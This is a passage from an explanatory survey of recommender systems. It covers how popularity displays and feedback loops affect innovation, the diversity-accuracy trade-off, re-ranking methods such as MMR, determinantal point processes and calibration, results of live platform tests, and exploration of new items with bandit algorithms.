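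People who could choose their sources mostly followed those with the most original ideas, and people who followed at least one popular source generally had better ideas than those who followed none. But by the fifth object, two people who had chosen the same two sources had more similar ideas than people who shared one source or none, although none of them saw each other's lists.

Baten and colleagues take this as evidence that following the same people makes ideas more alike. Alternatively, people who already think alike may choose the same sources. Among participants with assigned sources, pairs who shared both sources were no more alike than other pairs, which fits the second explanation better. Participants with sources, whether assigned or chosen, came up with more rare ideas than people who worked alone, and choosing sources gave no consistent advantage.

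The second experiment randomised the information that guided people's choices. Baten, Aslin and colleagues (2022), in *Novel idea generation in social networks*, divided followers into four groups of 72, who saw the same ideas but different follower counts for the sources:

- One group saw no counts.
- Another saw the true counts, which the researchers had recorded in the group without counts.
- A third saw false counts that swapped the two most popular sources with the two in the middle.
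- The last group saw the order reversed, so that the least popular sources appeared to be the most popular.

Sources with falsely inflated counts gained followers, and people rated their ideas as slightly more original. The group that saw the top and middle sources swapped produced the largest number of rare ideas, and its members' ideas overlapped least. The group that saw the reversed order did worst. Its members spread their attention most evenly, but their ideas overlapped most, probably because dull ideas prompt obvious ones.

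Showing the true counts made no detectable difference compared with showing none, which seems to conflict with the drawing experiment. But the Rochester counts came from a different group and did not change with the choices of the people who saw them, so there was no feedback loop. Followers also read every source's ideas before choosing, so they needed the counts less. Baten and colleagues note that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

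After the first experiment, the researchers suggested that social networks could offer people a more diverse set of accounts to follow, according to the University of Rochester. The second experiment supports the narrower advice of spreading attention only among people with good ideas. A platform would need a way to judge ideas other than follower counts, which depend on past attention. The experiment also relied on showing false numbers, which a real platform could hardly do, though it could recommend less famous people instead.

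### Settling too early

An older theory explains why seeing what works for others can slow a group down. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploring new possibilities from exploiting what people already know. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience tend to shift towards it, even when exploration would be better for them in the long run.

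March's model has 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts, and an organisation with an official view on each fact. People gradually adopt the official views. The official views also change to match the beliefs of members who are right about more of the facts than the organisation is. Nobody can check the facts directly, so the organisation can learn only from members who disagree with it.

Suppose a group's official view on one fact is wrong and a few members are right. If each of them has a 90% chance of adopting the official view every month, only one in a thousand will still hold the correct belief after three months. If the chance is 10%, 73% will. In March's simulations, groups whose members conformed slowly ended up knowing more. They learned most when the official view adapted quickly to members who were slow to adopt it.

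Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated networks of people who searched for solutions and copied each other directly. They represented the possible solutions as a "landscape" where height stands for quality. On a rugged landscape, with many separate peaks, less connected groups could outperform more connected ones because they kept a wider variety of solutions in use.

Suppose each person who searches alone has a 10% chance of finding the highest peak. If ten people search separately, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%. If they all copy whoever first finds a decent hill, the group is effectively making one search, and its chance is close to 10%.

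By the same reasoning, fast convergence helps when the landscape has only one peak, because everyone who climbs will reach it and copying gets them there sooner. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, concludes that densely connected groups do best on such easy problems, and that less efficient networks do better as problems get harder.

Experiments with people have not consistently confirmed the advantage of sparse networks. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), Mason and Watts found that better-connected groups scored higher even on complex landscapes, apparently because people's behaviour was noisy enough to preserve some variety. The paper also cites work by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which people in occasional contact could outperform those in constant contact, because the breaks let them explore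 independently.

The effect of connections may also depend on whether people are gathering information or coming up with theories. In an experiment with 16-person networks, *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found that dense clusters led people to gather more diverse information but come up with less diverse theories about it.

The rule people use for copying also matters. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* reports that well-connected groups do better when members follow the crowd than when they copy whoever is currently doing best. A new best solution spreads at once if everybody copies the leader, but gradually if people wait for others to adopt it, which leaves more time to look for alternatives. Following the crowd can therefore preserve more variety than copying the leader, although showing popularity counts reduced variety in the drawing experiment compared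 with showing no counts.

These models fit science and engineering better than music, because a technical solution works equally well however many people use it. A song loses some of its appeal when hundreds of others sound like it, so musicians have a reason to explore that the people in these models lack.

### Cheaper production and unexpected hits

Much more new work has appeared since the 1990s, which we would not expect if digital platforms only made creators more cautious. *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (Waldfogel, 2017) cites an industry estimate that launching a new artist's album the traditional way cost $1 million, whereas anyone can put a song on iTunes for about $10. In one database, the number of new songs grew from about 50,000 in 1988 to almost 350,000 in 2007. Netflix and Amazon were each streaming about twice as many films from 2010 as had reached American cinemas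 that year.

The number of new works doesn't measure how good or original they are. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, argue that extra releases are valuable because nobody can reliably predict which will succeed. Suppose 30 songs are ready and a record label can afford to release ten. If the label can predict quality perfectly, it releases the ten best, and any extra releases would be worse. If it can't predict quality at all, the best song is twice as likely to be rejected as released.

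Real labels can predict only partly which songs will sell. The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008, and Aguiar and Waldfogel used sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate how much this benefited consumers. They estimated that the benefit was nearly 20 times as large as it would have been if labels had known in advance which songs would sell. They are less sure of the absolute size of the benefit, and the ratio depends on how well labels can forecast. Independent labels and new artists have also taken a growing share of the sales charts, which fits their account.

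Benner and Waldfogel found a similar change in film. *Changing the channel* (2023) reports growth in intended blockbusters, in very cheap films, and in films with budgets between $100,000 and $10 million that target smaller audiences through digital channels. Newcomers, rather than the major studios, made most of the last group. These films were new products aimed at neglected audiences, which is some evidence of variety, but their budgets don't show whether their stories or styles were original.

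Established companies may have become more cautious over the same period. According to *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2025), Benner and Waldfogel found that after music went digital, major labels released fewer albums and relied more on artists who had already succeeded, while independent labels released more of them.

Falling costs, rather than recommenders, explain most of the growth in new works. The tripling in music came before streaming services with personalised recommendations went mainstream in the early 2010s. Recommenders may still have helped people find unexpected successes, but so did other tools. Waldfogel points to the review site Metacritic, which collects reviews of about 1,000 albums a year, while traditional radio gives broad exposure to only about 300 artists.

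Cheap production and popularity displays can therefore have opposite effects on innovation, and the drawing experiment gives a rough idea of their relative size. If 25% of 100 works are disruptive, there are 25 disruptive works. If the number of works triples but popularity counts lower the disruptive share to 22%, there are 66. Editing a single pixel is a poor proxy for making an album, and audiences might never come across most of the extra works. Still, a field could become more cautious on average while producing more disruptive works.

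### Evidence from working recommenders

Schnidman's study comes closest to linking a deployed recommender to the kind of work people make. It combines 160 million Spotify listening sessions from 2018 with data on the songs in Spotify's daily Top 200 charts. Listeners were more likely to play longer songs, but the recommender was more likely to suggest shorter ones. Schnidman finds that labels responded to the recommender by releasing shorter songs.

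He then built a model of listeners, the recommender and labels to estimate what would happen with other recommenders. In the model, a label releases a song if it expects the song to earn more than it costs. The table compares two alternatives with Spotify's personalised system.

| Instead of Spotify's recommender | Average song length | Listeners' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 33 seconds longer | −4% |
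| Most popular songs | 12 seconds shorter | −13% |

With random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender, song lengths would also vary more and labels would release fewer songs. Schnidman concludes that the recommender has reduced the variety of music but increased the number of songs and made listeners better off. A chart of the most popular songs would have changed song length further in the same direction, so the effect of personalisation falls between those of no recommendations and a best-seller list, as it often did for concentration.

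These estimates come from a model, not an experiment. Song length is also a crude indicator of novelty, since a short song can be original. The estimates cover only songs that reached the Top 200, whereas new styles often start among musicians with small audiences. Streaming services usually pay according to an artist's share of all plays, which rewards shorter songs regardless of what the recommender does.

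Research on books can't separate the effects of recommenders from those of cheap distribution either. *Product Digitization and Differentiation Strategy Change* (2024) finds that publishers relied more on content to set their books apart once e-books made physical features matter less. It suggests that this change may have required both unlimited online shelf space and recommendation engines to help readers judge books they hadn't read.

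Other field tests measure how much attention new work gets. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), for example, compares six changes to YouTube Music's home page meant to stop its recommender from repeatedly favouring familiar music. Such tests can show whether listeners hear more new releases, but not whether those releases are innovative, since a new song may sound just like older ones.

There are arguments about whether showing what is popular slows innovation in science, but little direct measurement. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) argues that Google Scholar and Web of Science shape the content of research as well as helping people find it. If a search tool lists much-cited papers first, researchers in a field will tend to start from the same few, much like the participants who picked the most popular drawing. Science would be a good place to test this because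 papers list the work they build on, while songs and films rarely do.

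## Does a more varied list cost accuracy?

A platform that wants to broaden what its users consume can start by making each user's list more varied. Whether this reduces accuracy, and by how much, depends on how engineers measure accuracy. They have usually expected a loss, because a varied list swaps some items of high predicted relevance for lower-scoring ones.

Suppose a viewer wants a film of genre A with probability 0.6 and one of genre B with probability 0.4. The page has room for two films, and the viewer will watch one. Two A films have an average relevance of 0.6 and satisfy the viewer 60% of the time. A pair with one film of each genre has an average relevance of 0.5 but satisfies the viewer every time.

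If people use everything on the list, however, average relevance is the right measure, and variety lowers accuracy. Someone who plays two songs in the background hears 1.2 suitable songs on average from two A songs but only 1.0 from a mixed pair.

The result also changes if the system is bad at choosing within a genre. Suppose a film of the right genre pleases the viewer only half the time. Two A films then succeed 45% of the time and the mixed pair 50%. If the chance is only 20%, two A films succeed 21.6% of the time and the mixed pair 20%, because a second A film now adds more to the chance of success than a B film does. In this example, the mixed pair is better whenever the chance is above one third.

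### People who need only one good item

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) works out what a longer list should contain if people use only the best few items. This assumption seems realistic for many services. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) notes that users interact with a recommender only a few times before choosing something or leaving.

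In the model, a viewer wants exactly one genre at a time, say romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. Films of the wrong genre are worth nothing, and the system doesn't know in advance which films of the right genre will be best. If their values follow an exponential distribution, the expected value of the best of *a* films grows roughly like log *a*. A list with a₁ romances and a₂ action films is therefore worth about

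0.7 log a₁ + 0.3 log a₂

If a list has a₁ romances and a₂ action films, another romance adds about 0.7/a₁ to its value and another action film adds about 0.3/a₂. These gains are equal in the best list, so 70% of its films are romances. If the viewer watched everything on the list, each romance would be worth more than each action film, and the best list would contain only romances.

The right amount of variety also depends on how much films differ within a genre. The table applies Peng and colleagues' formulas to a viewer who watches one film from a long list.

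| Value of films in the right genre | Share of romances in the best list |
|---|---|
| Each pleases or doesn't, with the same chance | 50% |
| Spread evenly between zero and a maximum | 60% |
| Exponential, so a few are much better than most | 70% |
| Pareto with exponent 2, so a few are outstanding | 84% |

When a few films are outstanding, adding more romances is worthwhile because each one might be outstanding. When all films are about equally likely to please, the first few romances are enough for anyone who wants one, and the remaining places are better used for action films, for the users who prefer those.

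A genre can need more space because each of its items is less likely to please. Peng and colleagues give the example of grocery shops, which sell more milk than ice cream but give ice cream more shelf space. Suppose any one kind of milk suits 90% of people who want milk, and any one kind of ice cream suits 20% of people who want ice cream. By their formula, a very large shop should stock about ten times as many kinds of ice cream as milk, no matter how many more customers want milk.

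Most of these results are exact only for long lists, and the model assumes that the system knows how likely the viewer is to want each genre. The model also gives no value to variety itself. Peng and colleagues see this omission as a strength, because variety turns out to be useful even to people who don't value it for its own sake.

### Accuracy tests that reward hits

The usual accuracy test hides some of a user's past choices and counts how many the recommender recovers. It counts every match, as if people used the whole list, and it favours popular items.

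*Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues, 2008) shows how much the treatment of popularity matters by comparing two algorithms. Suppose a user has liked one film. A blockbuster with 1,000 fans shares 50 of them with that film, and an obscure film with 4 fans shares 3. If all these fans have liked the same number of films, the first algorithm, ProbS, ranks by the number of shared fans, so it puts the blockbuster higher, with 50 against 3. The second, HeatS, divides that number by the film's total number of fans, so it puts the obscure film higher, with 75% against 5%. The discounting filter in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation made a similar correction for popularity.

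When the researchers hid a tenth of the choices at random in a sample of Netflix ratings, ProbS was the most accurate method, and HeatS did worse than a plain list of popular films. When they hid only choices of films with fewer than 100 fans, all the methods did badly, but HeatS was the most accurate, and the popularity list recovered practically none of the hidden films in its top 20.

Zhou and colleagues also combined the two algorithms by dividing by only part of a film's popularity. On the Netflix data, the best-tuned hybrid recovered 16.5% more hidden choices in the top 20 than ProbS and scored 28.5% higher on how much users' lists differed. On data from a music rating site, the gains were 10.8% and 20.1%. On a bookmarking site, the same tuning lowered accuracy in the top 20 by 6.0%, though another setting improved every measure.

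So a recommender that suggests popular items too often can become both more accurate and more diverse, even on a test that favours such items. But diversity here means how much users' lists differ from one another and how obscure the recommended items are. The study does not measure the variety within one user's list, which most re-ranking methods try to increase.

### Maximal marginal relevance

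Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed the simplest well-known re-ranking method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), in 1998 for ordering documents. It builds the list one item at a time and always adds the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. When it is 1, the method ignores similarity.

Suppose three films, A1, A2 and B, have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70. A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to A2 and 0.1 to B. MMR puts A1 first because it has the highest relevance and the list is still empty, so no similarity penalty applies. The table shows the scores of A2 and B for second place.

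| | A2 | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 | 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 | 0.49 − 0.03 = 0.46 | B |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.765 − 0.09 = 0.675 | 0.63 − 0.01 = 0.62 | A2 |

The choice switches at a λ of about 0.84. The method doesn't determine whether a λ above or below that value is better, so engineers have to find a good weight by experiment. The result also depends on how they measure similarity, as does any measure of a list's variety.

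MMR penalises a candidate only for its similarity to the closest item already chosen. If the list contains one thriller, a second and a third thriller get about the same penalty, so a user with many high-scoring thrillers can still end up with a list full of them.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores whole sets of items. Each item has a quality score q, such as the predicted chance of a click, and each pair of items has a similarity. The score of a set S is

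(product of q² over the items in S) × det(K)

where K is the table of similarities between the items, with ones on its diagonal. If lists of numbers represent the items, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape they span. Similar items point in nearly the same direction and span very little.

For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². A1 and A2 therefore score 0.90² × 0.85² × 0.19 = 0.11, while A1 and B score 0.90² × 0.70² × 0.99 = 0.39, so the DPP ranks the mixed pair well above the similar one. Engineers can give quality more weight by raising the quality scores to a power. In this example, a power of 5 is enough to make A1 and A2 the higher-scoring pair.

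Unlike MMR, the determinant also depends on how many similar items the set already has. If every pair of films in a group has a similarity of 0.9, adding the second film multiplies the determinant by 0.19 and adding the third multiplies it by 0.15.

A system can use these scores in two ways. One is to look for the set with the highest score. There are far too many sets to check them all, so in practice the software adds one item at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) presents a much faster way to do this, and a variant that applies the penalty only between items close together in the list. In an online test at the streaming service Hulu, the method gave a better balance between relevance and variety.

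The other way is to draw a set at random, with probabilities in proportion to the scores. If A2 and B also have a similarity of 0.1, the draw gives A1 and B 46% of the time, A2 and B 41%, and A1 and A2 13%. Users then see something new when they refresh the page, and the platform learns about more items. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) uses random draws for these reasons. However, the draw often misses the best set, because mediocre sets vastly outnumber excellent ones when the pool is large.

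### Calibration

MMR and DPPs push every user's list towards variety, although people differ in how much they want. Calibration instead matches the list to the mix of the user's past interests. Harald Steck of Netflix proposed it in 2018. In his example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action. Peng and colleagues' model gives a reason for this rule, because the proportional mix is best when film values follow an exponential distribution and the viewer watches one film.

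The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(g) ln(p(g)/q(g)), where p(g) is genre g's share of the user's history and q(g) is its share of the list. The divergence is infinite if a genre in the history is missing from the list, so Steck mixes a small amount of p, typically 1%, into q. For the romance fan, a list of ten romances has a divergence of 1.13. Replacing one romance with an action film reduces it to 0.15, a second replacement to 0.03, and a third to zero. Including at least one film from a neglected genre therefore matters much more to the measure than matching the exact proportions.

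The software then looks for the list with the highest value of (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × divergence, usually by adding one item at a time. A higher λ gives more weight to the mix here, whereas in MMR it gives more weight to relevance.

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers on calibration. They point out that it can reduce variety for someone whose past interests were narrow, and that old interests may no longer matter. It can also preserve a narrowness that earlier recommendations caused.

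There is little evidence from real users. In one review, 88% of the papers tested calibration only on past data, and there was just one field test. In that test, Klimashevskaia and co-authors calibrated the popularity of the recommendations and promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate.

### What live tests have found

Early live results were encouraging. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) re-ranked recommendations with a DPP and reported substantial increases in short-term and long-term engagement. *CAViaR* (2023), tested on a video service, instead predicts how much a lack of variety around a video lowers engagement with it. Accounting for variety is then part of predicting engagement accurately, with no separate penalty. Engagement rose by 1.7% and daily active users by 1.5%.

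A French test shows how much accuracy a more varied list can lose. The government's pass Culture scheme gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on culture through an app, partly to broaden their interests. Most of them use it for books or cinema tickets. In a ten-day test with about 400,000 users, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the existing recommender with two versions that used a determinantal point process (DPP) to choose 60 items from 1,000 candidates. One version considered both variety and each user's predicted interest, and the other considered only variety.

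| | Click rate | Variety of the list (volume) | Novelty score, out of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.54% | 1 | 3.13 |
| DPP with predicted interest | 0.34% | 12 times as high | 3.51 |
| DPP without predicted interest | 0.29% | 15.8 times as high | 3.59 |

The novelty score gives points for items from categories, venues and genres that are new to the user. It rose by 12% with the first DPP, but the click rate fell by 37%. If the items people clicked were as novel on average as the items they saw, the total novelty of clicked items fell by about 29%, so users may have discovered less from the more varied lists.

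Ibrahim and colleagues measured clicks rather than bookings, and over only ten days, which is a short time for users to develop a new interest such as theatre. Their DPP also replaced most of the list at once, and they plan to give predicted interest more weight. The result is therefore good evidence that too much variety can reduce clicks, but not that a milder change would have done so.

Recent tests elsewhere made smaller changes and found small gains:

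- The Chinese online retailer JD tested a new re-ranking model on its home page for seven days. *DEGR* (2026) reports that the model raised the click rate by 1.22% with a constraint that encourages variety, and by 0.72% without it.
- The Chinese video platform Kuaishou tried a new training method on a tenth of its traffic. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that the number of categories in which users showed a real interest rose by 0.097% and daily active users by 0.069%. Watch time and completed plays did not suffer.
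- The Chinese shopping app Dewu added a source of candidates based on up to 16 interests that a user's searches suggested. According to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the measures of novelty rose by nearly 5% and the measures of engagement by 0.07% to 0.3%.

The JD test also shows how poorly past data can predict the value of variety. On past data, the model scored almost the same on a standard ranking measure with the constraint (0.7493) as without it (0.7486). But in the live test, the constraint accounted for about two fifths of the gain in clicks.

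The evidence probably makes variety look better than it is, because companies are more likely to publish changes they kept. Many of the tests also changed several things at once. The JD comparison is more useful than most because the two versions differed only in the constraint.

The effect of variety can also change over time. When Pinterest removed the step that varies its home feed, people saved more posts on the first day but fewer by the second week. One measure of time spent fell by more than 2% in the first week, according to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises companies' engineering posts. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest's explanation that "visually repetitive content is less engaging". Similarly, in the YouTube test, the gain from a more varied home page kept growing for months. If people enjoy repetition at first and tire of it later, a test of only a few days will underestimate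 the value of variety.

### When people want less variety

The best evidence that the right amount of variety differs between users comes from Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods. In *PCap*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) limited how many candidates could come from any one product category, such as furniture or cars. They applied these caps before the ranking stage, when the candidates were still spread over many machines. MMR and DPPs were unsuitable at that point because they need the scores of all candidates in one place.

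The researchers ran two tests. The first compared no caps with nearly uniform caps, which differed only between buyers and non-buyers. The second compared the nearly uniform caps with personalised ones. To personalise the caps, the researchers sorted users into six groups by how many categories they clicked on and how evenly they spread their clicks, then set looser caps for people with narrow interests and tighter ones for people with broad interests.

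| Change in | Uniform caps, compared with no caps | Personalised caps, compared with uniform caps |
|---|---|---|
| Listings viewed | +0.31%* | +0.22%* |
| Clicks on listings | +0.03% | +0.23%* |
| Conversations in which the seller replied | −0.26% | +0.11% |
| Sessions | +0.05% | +0.17%* |

Uniform caps led people to scroll past more listings but not to click on more. Personalised caps raised both, partly by reducing variety. Feed diversity fell by about 1% for the two groups with the narrowest interests. The only statistically significant rise was 0.25%, for the group with the broadest interests. The groups were roughly equal in size, so average diversity fell by about 0.35% relative to the uniform caps. For people whose interests were of average breadth, the best cap was about the same as the uniform one.

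People who browse a narrow range of items on a marketplace often have a specific purpose. Someone looking for a used fridge wants to compare fridges, and doesn't want to see more of them after buying one. Their recommendations should be uniform before the purchase and varied after it, but their click history may not show the change in time.

A large music-streaming service tested whether recommending more varied videos leads people to watch more varied ones. Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* that it didn't for users as a whole, who also clicked on something on slightly fewer days. But among active users, who account for most of the consumption, a 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations raised the diversity of consumption by 0.55%, and they consumed about as much as before. Chen and colleagues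 link this to the system's more accurate predictions of active users' preferences. A varied list is more likely to succeed if the system can predict which unfamiliar things a person might like, and it has too little data to do this for occasional visitors.

People may also prefer what they know. In an experiment with 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat, Huang, Ji and Lin (*Algorithms vs. Peers*, 2025) found that users preferred redundant, less diverse content. At Spotify, Anderson and colleagues found that recommendations worked better for people who listened to a narrower range.

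Preferences change during the day too. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Spotify has used since March 2025 to set the mix of music and podcasts on its home page. The system learns which mix is most likely to lead to a stream, given the user's habits, the time and the device. For 1.5% of choices it tries a different mix to learn. Choosing that mix completely at random worked less well than staying close to the user's usual one, because random mixes were often far from what people wanted.

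Spotify compared this system with Steck's calibration based on the past 90 days. The rate at which people streamed the podcasts they were shown rose by 36.6%, the rate for all content by 3.93%, and total listening time by 1.28%. Both versions were calibrated, so the test measures the benefit of choosing the right mix for the moment, not of calibration. The podcast rate could have risen because the system showed podcasts at better times, even if it didn't show more of them.

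A recommender can also let people choose how much variety they want. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) describes a field experiment on MovieLens that did this. The software sorted all films into 24 clusters, and the chosen level of variety determined how many clusters supplied the first 72 recommendations. Level 3, for example, used 15. This avoids guessing people's preferences from clicks, but it helps only those who change the setting.

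The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Two very different videos can serve the same purpose, such as passing ten minutes on a train, while two similar ones may serve different purposes. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a later YouTube system that plans the whole page around users' possible reasons for visiting, rather than only around how much the videos differ.

### Varied lists can still show everyone the same items

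MMR, DPPs and calibration usually build each user's list without accounting for what other users are seeing, so they can make every list more varied while concentrating attention on fewer items.

Suppose a music service recommends the same two rock tracks to 50 rock fans and the same two jazz tracks to 50 jazz fans. The four tracks share the exposure equally, so the HHI is 0.25. The service then replaces each person's second track with the most popular track from the other genre. Every list now covers two genres instead of one, but all 100 people see the same two tracks, and the HHI doubles to 0.5.

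A re-ranker could instead choose a different jazz track for each rock fan, which would spread exposure more widely. But the system has little information about a rock fan's taste in jazz. In Aridor and colleagues' model, a recommender with little information relies on general appeal, so the most likely choice is a jazz hit. Variety within a list can therefore strengthen popularity bias, because it includes genres where the system has little evidence of the user's taste.

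Random draws from a determinantal point process give people with similar tastes different lists, which should spread exposure over more items. Calibrating popularity to each user's history can also help less popular items, though someone who has mostly watched hits will still get mostly hits. Zhou and colleagues' hybrid makes users' lists less alike by discounting popularity directly.

A system can also build all users' lists together. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a method by Seymen and co-authors that fills one place in every user's list at a time, checking how far the lists as a whole are from their targets before filling the next. This is much slower than building each list separately, which is a serious obstacle for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The targets are also still the users' past interests, so the method would spread attention evenly over the catalogue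 only if those interests were already evenly spread.

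## How can new and niche work get a chance to be seen?

Re-ranking each user's list for variety can still leave everyone seeing the same popular items. To give new and niche items more exposure, a platform has to change how it divides impressions across the whole catalogue. Every method takes impressions away from items that people already like, so it matters how much this worsens recommendations and whether the platform learns enough from it to make up for the loss.

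### Discounting popularity

The simplest method needs only a count of each item's past impressions and clicks. Engineers can apply it in training by weighting each click in inverse proportion to the item's impressions, so that an item with 1,000 clicks from 10,000 impressions no longer looks a hundred times as popular as one with 10 clicks from 100. The method works worst for items with little data, and it can't help items that nobody has seen. An item with one lucky click from two impressions appears to have a click rate of 50%, so engineers usually cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

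Engineers can also discount popularity when ranking, as the discounting filter in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation did. One version divides an item's predicted click rate by its past clicks raised to a power γ. Suppose a hit has 10,000 past clicks and a predicted rate of 12%, and a niche item has 100 past clicks. When γ is 0.1, the niche item ranks higher if its predicted rate is above 7.6%. When γ is 0.5, it needs only a rate above 1.2%, so people could be shown items they are much less likely to want. The formula also doesn't distinguish between items that are popular because they are good and items that are popular because the system kept showing them.

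Short tests may also favour popular items. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) notes that promoting them can look better in a field test even if some long-tail recommendations would raise sales later.

Gediminas Adomavicius and YoungOk Kwon proposed a more cautious rule in 2012. It reorders only the items that the system already expects the user to like. If the threshold is a predicted rating of 4.5 out of 5 and three films have predictions of 4.9, 4.7 and 4.6, the rule puts the least popular first. A film with a prediction of 4.2 stays below all three. Adomavicius and Kwon measured aggregate diversity as the number of different items that appear in at least one user's list.

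Predictions for obscure films are based on few ratings, so some of the films just above the threshold are there by mistake, and the rule moves those to the top. The measure is also easy to raise. Showing each of 1,000 obscure films to one of a million people adds 1,000 to the count but barely changes which films get attention.

### What a trial costs

Neither method produces data about items that nobody has tried. To get that data, the platform has to explore by showing those items to people. Suppose users click on established items in 12% of impressions, and the platform gives 100 new items 100 impressions each. Five of the new items have a true click rate of 20%, and the other 95 have a rate of 5%.

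| | Impressions | Clicks | Clicks from established items instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of 100 new items | 10,000 | 575 | 1,200 |
| The 5 good items afterwards | 50,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 10,575 | 7,200 |

The trial loses 625 clicks. If the platform then finds the five good items and gives each 10,000 impressions, they earn 4,000 more clicks than established items would have, for a net gain of 3,375. The platform breaks even once each good item has had about 1,560 further impressions. A song can easily reach that number, but a news story may be out of date before it does.

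One hundred impressions are enough to tell these items apart. If the platform keeps every item with at least 12 clicks, it will usually keep all five good ones and, on average, fewer than one of the others. Dropping any item with fewer than three clicks after 40 impressions avoids about 270 of the 625 lost clicks, and each good item has less than a 1% chance of being dropped at that point.

### Bandit algorithms

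Bandit algorithms continuously decide which items to show. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm estimates each item's appeal and how uncertain that estimate is, and it shows uncertain items more often than their estimated appeal alone would justify.

Thompson sampling, a common version, draws a random value from each item's plausible range and ranks the items by those draws. The new item with 2 clicks in 10 impressions had an estimate of 10.9%, which left it permanently behind a familiar item at 12.0%. Because its range is wide and the familiar item's is narrow, Thompson sampling would rank the new item first about a third of the time. As its data accumulate, its range shrinks and it either rises or falls in the ranking.

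Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, adapted this idea for a Google short-video service with billions of users. In a six-week test against the existing recommender, which had no explicit exploration, positive interactions with newly published videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of topics that a user responded to positively rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

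Cruder exploration, such as boosting random items from categories a user hasn't seen recently, can fail. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in the video feed of the Chinese shopping app Taobao, where such categories make up only 6.2% of what the feed shows. The boost raised the number of new categories people discovered by only 0.12% and lowered video views by 0.17%, and neither change was statistically significant.

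Part of the problem was that the ranking model overestimated clicks by 4% for familiar categories but by 15% for unfamiliar ones, and by 24% when the platform boosted the unfamiliar ones. When the model has no information about a user's interest in gardening videos, for example, it bases its prediction on the behaviour of people who watch them.

Fan and colleagues did better by collecting items that scored highly for a user but were never shown because other items took their place. Saving these for 30 days so they could be recommended later raised the number of discovered categories by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%. When they saved the items for only one day, most of the gain disappeared.

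Taobao's method helps users find new subjects, but it may not help new creators. Su and colleagues distinguish introducing users to unfamiliar content, which Taobao's method does, from making fresh and long-tail items discoverable. An item that the ranker models too poorly to score highly never enters the saved pool, so a truly new kind of video would still be left out.

Bandits can also explore too narrowly. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that two of Google's exploration models learn from users' past moves between interests in the system, so the feedback loop still limits them. It proposes having a language model suggest new interests, and in live tests the resulting recommendations were more novel and of better quality.

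Exploration helps a system learn what people will watch, which may not be what they would choose on reflection. Luo and colleagues think the temporary boost in the Chinese bedtime campaign revealed that some users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had predicted. The recommender went on using this information for weeks, so the campaign kept people up although it was meant to get them to sleep.

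### Choosing the trial audience

Many platforms test each upload on a small group of viewers. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, describe the usual pattern from their own experience of making videos. The platform shows a new video to perhaps 100 people, moves it to a pool of 500 if it beats the average for similar videos, and continues in larger steps. The numbers are illustrative, because platforms rarely publish the real ones.

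The choice of viewers matters most for niche work. Suppose a video about restoring clocks has a 50% chance of a click from 5% of users and a 2% chance from everyone else. Its average click rate is 4.4%, so with 100 random viewers it would look just like the 95 weak items in the earlier example.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, try to avoid showing new videos to people who are unlikely to enjoy them. Their filter, tested on a Google short-video service, checks a user's predicted satisfaction with a video against the video's satisfaction rate so far. If the prediction is more than two standard deviations below that rate, the system doesn't show that user the video. For example, if a video has satisfied 30 of its first 100 viewers, the cutoff is about 21%, so a user with a prediction of 15% would not see it.

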